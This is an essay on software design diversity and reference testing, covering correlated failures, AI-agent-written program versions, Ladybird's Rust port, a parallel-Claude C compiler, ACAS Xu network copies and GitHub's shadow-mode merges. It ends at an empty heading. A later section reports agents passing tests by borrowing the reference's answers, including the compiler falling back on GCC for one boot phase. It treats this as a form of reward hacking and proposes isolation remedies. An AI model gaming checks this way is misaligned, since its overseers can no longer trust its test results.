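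Knight and Leveson's case against independence is stronger than their critics' case for it. A group at NASA that included Kelly collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and also rejected independence. The critics did have a point about program quality. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later experiment with strict rules for communication and much more acceptance testing, after which 11 of 12 programs had no faults left. With only one faulty program, no two could fail together. This result supports careful development, but it doesn't show that the faults that survive careful development are independent.

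Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculates from the experiment's data that an average program failed on 698 cases in a million and an average group of three on 37, which is 19 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been about 640 times better. In the NASA tests, which covered six conditions with different simulated sensor failures, the improvement ranged from 2 to 64 times. Adding a second or third program clearly helps, but nobody could have predicted how much from the reliability of the single programs.

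### Why differences in difficulty produce joint failures

Two programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers did not influence each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and pick one at random. Let θ(x) be the probability that it fails on input x. A second program, picked independently, also fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². For that one input, the failures are independent. But engineers want to know what happens over all the inputs that occur in use, so they have to take the average:

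P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program, so if programs failed independently, two of them would fail together with probability (E[θ])². The variance of θ measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, which is rare in real tasks.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.001² of inputs, or 1 in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

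The reason is that the first program's failure shows that the input is hard, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 0.1% to 10%. If one program served as the reference for the other, it would therefore expose 90% of the other's errors, not the 99.9% expected under independence. The correlation between the two sets of errors, as Gorbett and colleagues define it, is only about 0.1, so even a small correlation can multiply c by 100.

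Larger groups of programs also fail more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical but plausible distribution of input difficulty in which an average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote needs 17 versions from that population to fail less than once in a billion inputs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. If more than half of all possible programs would fail on some input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

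The formula gives an average over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs even when their programmers found the same inputs difficult. The formula is also hard to put numbers into. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that estimating θ for a given input would take many independently developed programs. A team with one reference and one network doesn't have enough programs to do this.

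Difficulty can come from the structure of the task as well as from people's misunderstandings. Bishop describes an effect called error masking. Suppose an output is true if any one of several conditions is true. A program that gets one condition wrong still produces the right output whenever another condition is true, so its mistake is visible only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on a share m of inputs. If two programs get their conditions wrong independently, at rates a and b, their visible failure rates are am and bm, and they visibly fail together at rate abm. If those visible failures were independent, the joint rate would be abm². The true rate is 1/m times as high, which is again a factor of 100 if m is 1%.

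The launch interceptor program contains many operations of this kind, and Bishop suggests that it could be "something of a 'worst case'" for error masking. Other tasks may therefore produce less correlation than Knight and Leveson found. But masking depends on the task, not on who wrote the programs, so it would probably also affect a neural network that has to work out the same conditions.

### When the two programs come from different methods

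Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, may find different inputs difficult. Write θ_A(x) for the probability that a program built by method A fails on x, and θ_B(x) for method B. For a given x the two programs still fail independently, so over all inputs

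P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example with 1% of hard inputs, suppose that method B also has 1% of hard inputs and fails on them with probability 0.1. If these are the same inputs that are hard for method A, both programs fail on 100 inputs in a million, as before. If half of them are the same, both fail on 50 in a million. The rate falls to the 1 in a million that independence predicts when only 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, and with no overlap the two never fail together. Two methods whose hard inputs are mostly different can therefore still fail together dozens of times as often as independence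 predicts.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a mixed pair's joint failure rate is at most the geometric mean of the rates for two A programs and for two B programs. For example, if two hand-written programs would fail together on 1 input in 10,000, and so would two networks, then a hand-written program and a network would on average fail together on at most 1 input in 10,000. But if networks are much less reliable at the task, the mixed pair may still fail together more often than two hand-written programs.

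Negative correlation occurs in practice. Bishop reports an experiment with programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. In some pairs of faults, one program's mistake always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0. Only one of those values can be wrong for a given input, so the two programs never failed together. Other pairs had strong positive correlations.

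### Programs written by AI

Students and professional programmers are expensive, so for a long time few people could repeat the 1986 experiment. AI coding agents can now write dozens of versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch interceptor specification to five agent systems running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts, and 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. The researchers then ran those programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of their own Python reference implementation.

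Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, against 115.36 expected if they failed independently (z = 29.20). The gap was wider among the 13 programs written in Pascal, which failed together on 419 cases against an expected 2.7. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both had at least one failure, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

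Most of these failures come from a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the agents' programs instead compute the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points, which is much too large when the triangle is flat. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of failures, which depended on how to compare nearly equal angles, but using the circumcircle looks more like a mathematical error.

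Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The table compares their results with those of the 1986 experiment. Failure counts are per million cases, and the last row is calculated from the published failure rates.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
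| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
| The same, expected under independence | about 1.1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but voting helped them less. It cut their average number of failures to about a third, from 387.44 to 130.99. A simple explanation that fits the published figures is that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 cases. A three-program vote would then fail on those cases whenever at least two of its members were among the 18. That would be true of 5,406 groups, or 31%, which is close to the 5,452 groups that had at least one failure. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ would be about 0.38 on these 419 cases and close to zero almost everywhere else. Ron and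 colleagues call their result strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. It is useful on average, but a team that picked three of these programs at random would have had nearly a one in three chance of getting a group that failed on hundreds of cases.

One specification might be a special case, especially one with so much error masking. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, and then measured how much of the possible gain voting achieved:

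effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

Reliability is the share of problems on which a program or a vote passes every test. Effectiveness is the gain in reliability from voting divided by the gain that would occur if the programs failed independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so voting gave less than half the gain that independence would have given.

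The choice of model mattered most. Groups of three from a single model had an effectiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.44 when at least two models contributed. Using several programming languages raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. This fits Littlewood and Miller's theory, since changing the model is more like changing the method than changing the prompt is. But the best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly less than the strongest single model's 0.98.

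Nogueira and colleagues calculate how often independent programs would fail together by assuming that each program is equally likely to fail any test. But some tests are harder than others, so Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts an effectiveness below 1 even for programs that have nothing in common except which tests they find hard. To reduce this problem, Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately. About 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary tests, compared with about 72% on edge cases such as the largest allowed input, where an engineer would most want an independent check.

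The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same basic mistake. The task was to decide whether equal values on a grid were connected, but these programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Two programs with this mistake might fail on different tests and so look independent in a short trial.

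The study did not include the largest frontier models. The stronger models it tested made fewer errors and had less in common with other models, although programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Newer models may therefore differ more from one another, but each pair would have to be measured again.

### A hand-written program beside a neural network

All of these programs consist of explicit rules, whoever or whatever wrote them. *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1997) calls training a network "radically different" from conventional programming. A programmer can forget a case, as the students did with points on a line, whereas a network tends to do badly where its training data was sparse or misleading. The network may do well on a case that a programmer overlooked if the data contained enough examples of it. In Littlewood and Miller's terms,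 this is a reason to expect θ_A and θ_B to be large on different inputs.

There are also reasons to expect separately built programs to fail in the same ways, and the first is that they share a specification. According to Bishop, most N-version experiments found that common faults came mainly from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. Testing removes these faults less easily than others. In one experiment with reactor software, 10 of the 12 specification faults survived acceptance testing, compared with 8 of the other 92 faults. A network's training data and reward act as its specification. If the designers of the insulin reward and the writers of the dosing formula both forgot that exercise can lower glucose for hours, neither program will allow for it.

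Keeping the two teams apart does not prevent errors in the requirements they share, and it can make those errors more likely. Littlewood and colleagues report in their 2001 review that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because the method would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements.

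A shared sensor can also make both programs fail together. Suppose that the glucose sensor of the simulated patient adult#001 reads 200 mg/dL when the true value is 140. The basal-bolus formula then adds 1.68 units of insulin that the patient doesn't need. The network receives the same false reading and will probably also dose for high glucose, so the two doses are similar and the comparator reports agreement. Aircraft designers address this by measuring speed or altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles, which Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity. A reference for insulin could use a finger-prick reading instead of the wearable sensor. The disagreement rate would then go up, because ordinary differences between the two measurements would also lead to different doses.

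Shared training targets can be worse still. If engineers train a network on doses that the formula prescribed, the network learns the formula's mistakes too. The two programs then agree on the inputs where the reference was supposed to catch errors. A similar problem arises when engineers tune a reference on the reward that trained the network, as Fox and colleagues did with their PID controller.

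Direct measurements of how often a hand-written program and a network fail together seem to be scarce. In *Neural computing for software reliability*, Partridge and Sharkey (1994) explored using networks as alternative versions in a multiversion system, on the idea that versions trained differently would not share faults. That is a reason to try combining a network with a reference, but it doesn't give a value of c for the pair. The experiments with people and with coding agents don't give one either, because both produced conventional code. They do show that using different authors, languages and models is not enough to justify multiplying two error rates.

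A team can measure c for its own pair, but random testing is slow. If both programs have an error rate of 1% and fail independently, 10,000 inputs with known answers will contain one coincident failure on average. It is quicker to collect inputs on which the reference is known to be wrong and run the network on those. An independent network would get about one in 100 of these inputs wrong. If the network gets 20 of 100 wrong, c is 0.2% instead of 0.01%. The reference is then also wrong on a fifth of the network's errors, and the comparison misses those where the two wrong outputs match. The 100 inputs have to be typical of the reference's failures in use, so old bug reports would probably not be good enough.

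## Checking AI-written code and trained copies against the original program

A comparison is easiest to interpret when the reference is an existing program that the new system only has to reproduce. The reference's error rate e_R is then zero by definition, so the disagreement rate d equals the learned system's error rate e_L.

The copy of the original program may be a neural network trained on the original's outputs or ordinary code written by an AI coding agent. When an agent writes the code, the agent is the learned system, and the comparison checks only the code. A match is good evidence about that code until someone edits it, but only weak evidence about what the agent will write next.

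### Ladybird's JavaScript front end

Ladybird is a web browser written mainly in C++, a language in which a small mistake can give an attacker access to memory. In February 2026 its founder, Andreas Kling, replaced the front end of the browser's JavaScript engine with a version in Rust, which prevents most mistakes of that kind. The front end reads a script, arranges it into a syntax tree and converts the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the browser executes.

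In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), Kling describes how two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, translated the front end in response to hundreds of small prompts. Kling decided what to translate, in what order, and what the Rust code should look like, then asked different models to check the result for mistakes. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks. Kling estimates that it would have taken several months by hand.

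Kling required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical bytecode. JavaScript doesn't require this, since two correct front ends can put the same value in different registers and the script will still run properly. The Rust code copies the way the C++ version assigns registers so that the comparator can treat any difference as a fault, and nobody has to judge whether it matters. The drawback is that the Rust code is clumsier than it needs to be and has to reproduce any bugs in the C++ version's output. Kling put compatibility first and called correctness "a close second".

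According to Ladybird's February 2026 newsletter, the two versions produced identical outputs on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of the project's own tests, with no regressions. If the two versions differ on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all match is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. With 65,359 tests, 3/n is about 1 in 21,800. But that limit applies to ordinary browsing only if the tests are a random sample of the scripts on the web. Conformance tests are mostly short and each focuses on one feature, while a real page may combine hundreds of features in one long script.

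Kling therefore also browsed the web in a lockstep mode, in which both versions process every script and the browser checks that their outputs are identical. Ladybird's developers made the Rust version the default on all platforms and provided settings to return to C++ or to run both versions in lockstep. Lockstep browsing covers real scripts, but only those on pages somebody visits. If an agent had deliberately added a fault that appears on a single rare input, both the tests and the browsing would probably miss it, and someone would have to find it by reading the code.

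### What happened to the C++ version

The two versions coexisted for only about a month. In March 2026 the developers deleted the C++ front end, roughly 20,000 lines, according to Ladybird's newsletter for that month. They could then remove code that existed only to keep the two versions compatible, and tidy the Rust code, since its bytecode no longer had to match the C++ version's.

The deletion also ended the lockstep comparison. The old code is still in the project's history, but it lacks every feature developers have since added to JavaScript support, so it becomes less useful as a reference each month. Developers can now only run regression tests against stored outputs.

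Ladybird's developers have since moved other parts of the browser to Rust with similar checks. They compared the old and new HTML parsers on around 7,000 websites, according to Ladybird's May 2026 newsletter. For the CSS parser, which reads page styles, they ran both versions over the full test suite and deleted the C++ code only once no mismatches remained, according to the August 2026 newsletter.

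The developers used a different kind of reference for the browser's new style engine, which works out which style rules apply to each element of a page and saves time by recalculating only what has changed. They check every shortcut against a plain evaluator that stores no earlier results. They also recorded the engine's inputs during real browsing sessions, millions of events each, and replayed them, counting any divergence as a failure. The C++ front end had been a reference because it came first, and the developers stopped using it as one once they trusted its replacement. The plain evaluator will still be useful after the fast engine has changed many times, because it was chosen for its simplicity.

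### GCC as the reference for a new compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine code. In Anthropic's 2026 compiler project, 16 copies of the AI model Claude worked in parallel, without internet access, to write a new compiler for the C language. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they needed nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing to produce 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can compile Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

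Carlini used GCC, a long-established C compiler, as the reference and compared what the compiled programs did rather than their bytes. Two good compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source, and both results can be right.

The agents could work in parallel on test suites with hundreds of small programs, because each agent could take a different failing test. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder because it is one large program that either works or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler, then joined them into one kernel. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of the selected files with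 GCC and tried again. Each agent could then look for a different bug in a different set of files.

Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files and Claude's compiler mistranslates exactly one of them. An engineer compiles half the files with Claude's compiler and the rest with the reference compiler. If the kernel fails, the problem file is in the half that Claude's compiler handled; if it works, the file is in the other half. Each further build halves the number of files left to check, so ten builds are enough to find it. Comparing a kernel built entirely with Claude's compiler to one built entirely with the reference compiler would show only that the first one fails.

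The search is harder when two files fail only in combination. For example, Claude's compiler might make each file slightly too large, so that the kernel exceeds a size limit only when it contains both. If the two files are in different halves, the kernel works when Claude's compiler handles either half but fails when it handles both. The engineer can then leave the first half with Claude's compiler and search the second half for a file that makes the kernel fail. Next, the engineer leaves only that file in the second half with Claude's compiler and searches the first half for the other file. This takes about 20 builds instead of ten. Carlini found such pairs and isolated them with delta debugging, a systematic way of narrowing down combinations.

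Mixing files from the two compilers works only if both compilers follow the same conventions, such as where to put a function's arguments. If Claude's compiler consistently followed a different convention, a kernel it compiled alone might work while every mixed kernel failed. The method also assumes that GCC compiles every file correctly, which is reasonable for a kernel that people have compiled with GCC for decades.

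### Compressing the ACAS Xu tables

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it takes the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers computed these decisions instead of writing them by hand. They modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with given probabilities, and used dynamic programming, a classical algorithm, to calculate a score for every action in every state. The aircraft looks up its current state in the resulting table and takes the action with the highest score.

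The full table for aircraft collision avoidance needs hundreds of gigabytes, and it still took up more than 2 GB after its designers thinned it by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that anything under 120 MB would suit existing hardware. They trained a neural network to reproduce the thinned table, and the network took up 2.4 MB.

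The table was too large to carry on an aircraft, so nobody could run it beside the network in flight. Because the table is finite, Julian and colleagues could instead compare the two on the ground at every one of its 120 million states. The network chose a different action in 2.02% of them, or about 2.4 million. They had also trained the network on these states, which was appropriate because it was meant to memorise the table, though it would be a serious flaw in a test of how well a network handles new cases. The weakness of the comparison is that real aircraft are almost always between the listed states, where the table uses the nearest entry but the network calculates a new value.

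An average of this kind can hide where the mistakes are. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched on 92% to 99% of the states where the table's advisory is clear of conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of the states where the table advises a turn. One network matched on 97.8% of the clear-of-conflict states and 57.4% of the turn states. If 95% of all states were clear of conflict, that network would match on about 96% overall, even though it gives the wrong advisory in more than two-fifths of the states that call for a turn.

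Those low figures may not be entirely due to the networks. The five tables that Boniol and colleagues used have about 449 million states in total, while Julian and colleagues describe 120 million, so the networks probably learned from a different version of the tables. Julian and colleagues' own network kept 90% to 94% of the turning advisories, but only after they changed the training to penalise more heavily the errors that could alter the best action. With ordinary squared error, it kept 72% to 74%.

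The single network was about 50 times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, each covering part of the table. They then simulated 10 million encounters with an updated table and with successive versions of the networks. A reversal is a change from a left turn to a right turn or vice versa.

| | Near mid-air collisions in 10 million encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
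|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1,472 | 2.70% |
| First 45 networks | 1,846 | 4.75% |
| Networks trained without an abrupt penalty | 1,564 | 4.35% |
| Networks also trained for in-flight adjustments | 1,451 | 3.14% |

The first 45 networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table, even though plots of their advisories looked much like the table's. One cause was a penalty in the table that discourages ending an alert while the aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty starts abruptly, and networks reproduce sudden jumps badly because they are continuous functions. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back with a formula after the network calculated its scores.

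Comparing the stored advisories would not have revealed the other cause. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight before choosing an action. For instance, it lowers the score for clear of conflict when the previous advisory was a strong turn. Suppose the table scores clear of conflict at −1.0 and a strong left turn at −1.2, while the network scores them at −0.8 and −1.6. Both sets of scores favor clear of conflict. If the system then subtracts 0.5 from the clear of conflict score, the table's scores favor the strong left turn, while the network's still favor clear of conflict. Training had widened the gap between the best action's score and the rest, which helped the networks match the stored advisories but made their choices less responsive to later adjustments. An engineer has to compare the final outputs, after all adjustments, to detect this.

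The last set of networks had 21 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, a difference small enough to be chance. In some simulated encounters, a network avoided a near collision that the table did not, once by alerting seven seconds earlier and once by turning the other way. A test of how closely the networks match the table would count both differences as faults. Julian and colleagues attribute the avoided collisions to the networks' smoother behaviour between the states listed in the table.

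### Flying the copy and repairing it

Comparing single states also doesn't show whether a wrong advisory leads to a collision, because an aircraft passes through a series of states and later advisories may correct earlier ones. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from near mid-air collisions and worked backwards in one-second steps to find states from which the networks' advisories would lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even so, they usually found, within a minute of computing, an encounter that ended in a near collision. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks' advisories turned it back into that path.

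Random testing is much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran's simulations produced an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07. But a near collision in a simulation using the network doesn't show whether the fault was already in the original table or arose in the network. Finding out would require simulating the same encounter with the table.

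Engineers can also use the comparison to repair the copy. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked with two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran each network on every state in its table and stored the table's entry wherever the network was wrong. In use, the program first looks for the current state among the stored entries and runs the network only if it finds no match. The better networks reproduce at least 97% of the data, so the program needs few stored entries. The combined system is almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

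Christensen and colleagues describe its outputs as 100% correct, meaning that the outputs match the table at every listed state. The guarantee does not apply between those states. Other researchers built an earlier version that used formal verification to guarantee agreement over whole regions, but they demonstrated it only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

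A trained copy may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944 MB table to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB with binary decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns of decisions only once. The five diagrams total about 12 MB, under the 120 MB limit, and match the tables at every listed state. However, they keep only the advisories. ACAS Xu also needs the scores when there are several intruders, so the networks still have an advantage in that case.

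### Errors that the copy inherits

All of these comparisons measure fidelity, or how closely the copy's behavior matches the original's. If the designers of ACAS Xu gave too little weight to some kind of encounter, the table contains bad advisories for it. A perfect copy gives the same bad advisories, so the comparator records agreement.

To find such errors, engineers need a standard other than the original. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove whether a network obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range, and its developers used it to check ten rules on ACAS Xu networks. Boniol and colleagues then checked the same ten rules on the tables. Four rules failed on at least one of the five tables, and the counterexamples were actual table entries. Several of these four had held on the few networks where they were tested with Reluplex. Those networks followed the rules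 better than the tables did, but a test of fidelity to the tables would count the difference as error. The difference in versions may again explain part of this.

A failed rule doesn't prove that the table is wrong either, because the rule may be a poor description of what people want. One rule failed on 35 networks, but experts later accepted the behaviour, which came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the final authority should be the table or the rules that people expect it to follow. This is still open for ACAS Xu, so for now "correct" only means matching the table.

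### When the system learns from the reference or can read it

Copying the reference is harmless when people want a copy, but it becomes a problem when they also treat the reference as an independent check. For example, if a task has two possible outputs, and the reference and the learned system are each wrong on 1% of inputs, independently, they disagree on 1.98% of inputs, and comparing them reveals 99% of the system's errors. If engineers then train the system on the reference's outputs until the two always agree, the system is still wrong on 1% of inputs, but the comparison reveals none of its errors.

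The agreement still has some value because the upper bound e_L ≤ d + e_R holds. If careful testing has shown that the reference is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, a perfect copy is too. But engineers can no longer discover anything new by running the two together.

A system can also learn from a reference without anyone intending it. The agents that wrote the C compiler had no internet access, but their model was trained on public text and code that probably included a good deal about GCC. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner, who built a rival compiler called Clang, reviewed the project for Modular and found that its design documents show detailed knowledge of earlier compilers. He considers it ridiculous to criticise this, since he learned from GCC too. That is a fair defence of the compiler's quality, but the influence still matters for independence. If GCC's developers misread an obscure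 rule of C, the agents may have learned the same misreading, which would add to the mistakes that separately written programs share anyway.

The problem is worse if the system can obtain the reference's answers during testing. The measured disagreement rate then no longer describes what the system does by itself, so even the upper bound fails. Carlini reports an example in the C compiler. When an x86 computer starts Linux, it first runs 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kB. Claude's compiler could produce working code for this phase, but the code took up more than 60 kB. The agents could not fix that, so the finished compiler calls GCC for this phase. A test that checks only whether the kernel starts would record a success, although for this phase it would be comparing GCC with itself.

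This outcome can occur without anyone intending it. If an agent's task is to make a test pass, or if training rewards a network for agreeing with a reference, the disagreement rate becomes a proxy reward, and getting the answer from the reference is often the easiest way to lower it. Carlini warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the program that checks the agents' work is nearly perfect. Trained policies that rely on a fallback controller create a similar difficulty.

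### Hidden inputs, separate access and a second reference

The simplest remedy is to test the system on new inputs. A reference makes this easy because it supplies the expected output for any input that engineers can generate. If a system has memorised the answers to the old tests but differs from the reference on 1% of other inputs, 300 new random inputs have a 95% chance of revealing a mismatch. Engineers can use each set of new inputs for only one valid test, because once they correct the system using the mismatches, those inputs become part of its training.

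Hidden inputs do not help against a system that can call the reference, because the reference also works on new inputs. The two programs therefore need to run separately, ideally on different machines, with only the comparator receiving both outputs. To test the compiler, an engineer could build Linux on a computer without GCC, where any call to GCC would fail visibly. Carlini reports that Claude's compiler needs no help from GCC to compile the kernel for the other two processor families, ARM and RISC-V. A working kernel is therefore stronger evidence there, provided that the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, don't come from GCC either.

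Completely separating the agents from the reference makes development harder. The agents could fix the kernel bugs only because the mixed builds let them find the faulty files. A practical compromise is to let the agents use the reference while they work, then run the final test in an environment they cannot access, on inputs they have not seen.

Neither precaution can expose errors that the system inherited from the reference, because the reference gives the same wrong answers even on hidden inputs. Finding those errors requires a second reference that nobody used in training. For the C compiler, this could be Clang, though the agents probably know about Clang too. Ladybird's developers have used other browsers this way. They tested their new engine for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) with test suites from V8 and WebKit, the engines behind Chrome and Safari. For text editing,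 where no standard specifies how many keystrokes a single undo should remove, they ran a large test through other browsers and recorded the results. Random editing sequences then revealed several differences and a crash, according to Ladybird's July 2026 newsletter.

The second reference can be something other than a program that does the same job. For ACAS Xu, it could be a set of rules or a simulator that counts near collisions. Julian and colleagues used a simulator to find that the first 45 networks were more dangerous than the table, then used the results to decide how to improve the training. The final networks' good score in the same simulator is therefore weaker evidence. A fresh test would need encounters, or preferably a simulator, that played no part in those decisions.

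## Shadow mode: running one system without letting it act

Shadow mode runs a system on live inputs and records its outputs without letting them take effect. Engineers can therefore look for a new system's faults without letting it do damage. Live inputs also include situations missing from stored tests and simulated encounters, which contain only what somebody recorded or thought of. Ladybird's lockstep browsing, in which two front ends processed every page, worked in much the same way.

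### The procedure

Suppose a hospital wants to replace the basal-bolus formula in its insulin pumps with a neural network. The formula continues to set the doses while the network runs in shadow mode.

At each step, the pump's software gives both programs a copy of the same live input. If they read the sensor a minute apart, their doses may differ for that reason alone. Both programs then calculate a dose. Only the formula's dose goes to the pump, and the network should have no connection through which it could deliver insulin. The software logs the input, both doses, the version of each program and how long each one took.

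Engineers then sort the differences by cause. The network, the formula, or the input may be wrong, or both doses may be acceptable. They fix what they can and run the comparison again. Eventually they release the network or withdraw it. They should set the conditions for release beforehand, because after months of work on a network they may be tempted to explain away the last few differences.

GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) introduces a library of the same name that automates most of this. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, wrote it to help replace old parts of its own website. GitHub calls the old code the control and the new code the candidate. For each request, the library runs both in random order, compares the results and returns the control's. If the candidate crashes, the library logs the crash and the user never sees it. If both crash with the same error, the library counts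 that as a match.

The engineers wanted live data because old bugs leave faulty records behind. Users come to rely on how the old program handles those records, and nobody thinks to write tests for them. GitHub restricts the library to code that only reads data, because a candidate that writes to the same database would change what the control reads next.

### GitHub replaces its merge code

In 2015 GitHub used Scientist while replacing the code that merges two versions of a project. A merge should succeed if the two sets of changes are compatible and report a conflict otherwise. The old code was a shell script built on Git, the version-control program. The new code used libgit2, a separate implementation of Git's functions. People wrote both by hand, so this did not test a learned system, but GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* explains in unusual detail which side was wrong when they disagreed.

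The engineers started with 1% of requests, which was enough to find obvious crashes, and raised the share as they fixed the problems. The table lists the mismatches they describe.

| Mismatch | Cause | Code at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The old code ran out of time and the new code finished | Slow script | Old |
| The merges had different timestamps | The new code used the server's clock instead of a time supplied with the request | New |
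| Git deleted a file and libgit2 reported a conflict | Git ignored a change to the file's mode, which records its type and permissions | Old |
| Git accepted a file with 768 conflicts | The count wrapped round to zero | Old |
| Git merged easily and libgit2 reported thousands of conflicts | libgit2 lacked a step for choosing the version from which both sides had started | New |

The fourth case is a fault that nobody would have thought to test for. Git's merge program returns the number of conflicts as its exit code, and zero means success. The shell keeps only the lowest eight bits of that code, which is the remainder after division by 256. Since 768 is three times 256, a file with 768 conflicts produced an exit code of zero and passed as a clean merge.

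GitHub says the two faults in Git's merge results had gone undetected for years. The engineers investigated each mismatch and corrected Git. If they had treated the old code as an exact reference, as Kling did with Ladybird's C++ front end, they would have had to copy both faults into the new code.

The logs also showed that when a merge had conflicts, Git sometimes stopped after 3 milliseconds while libgit2 continued for more than 8 seconds. The engineers logged every run of the new code that took over 5 seconds, left the experiment on overnight and worked through the list each morning. After four days, the experiment ran on all requests for 24 hours with no mismatches or slow runs. GitHub puts the total at tens of millions of merges. The engineers then switched to the new code and deleted the old.

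That is strong evidence for ordinary merges. It is weaker for merges where the old code timed out, because the engineers excluded them from the comparison. Those merges had no reference result and were probably among the largest. A single clean day could also miss inputs that occur only once a month.

GitHub (2023) describes how, eight years later, engineers replaced libgit2 itself with a newer merge method, including for rebases, which reapply a series of changes on top of newer code. They first ran test rebases of every open proposal in the company's main repository and compared the results. Then they set up another Scientist experiment, this time with libgit2 as the control.

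### Before release and after it

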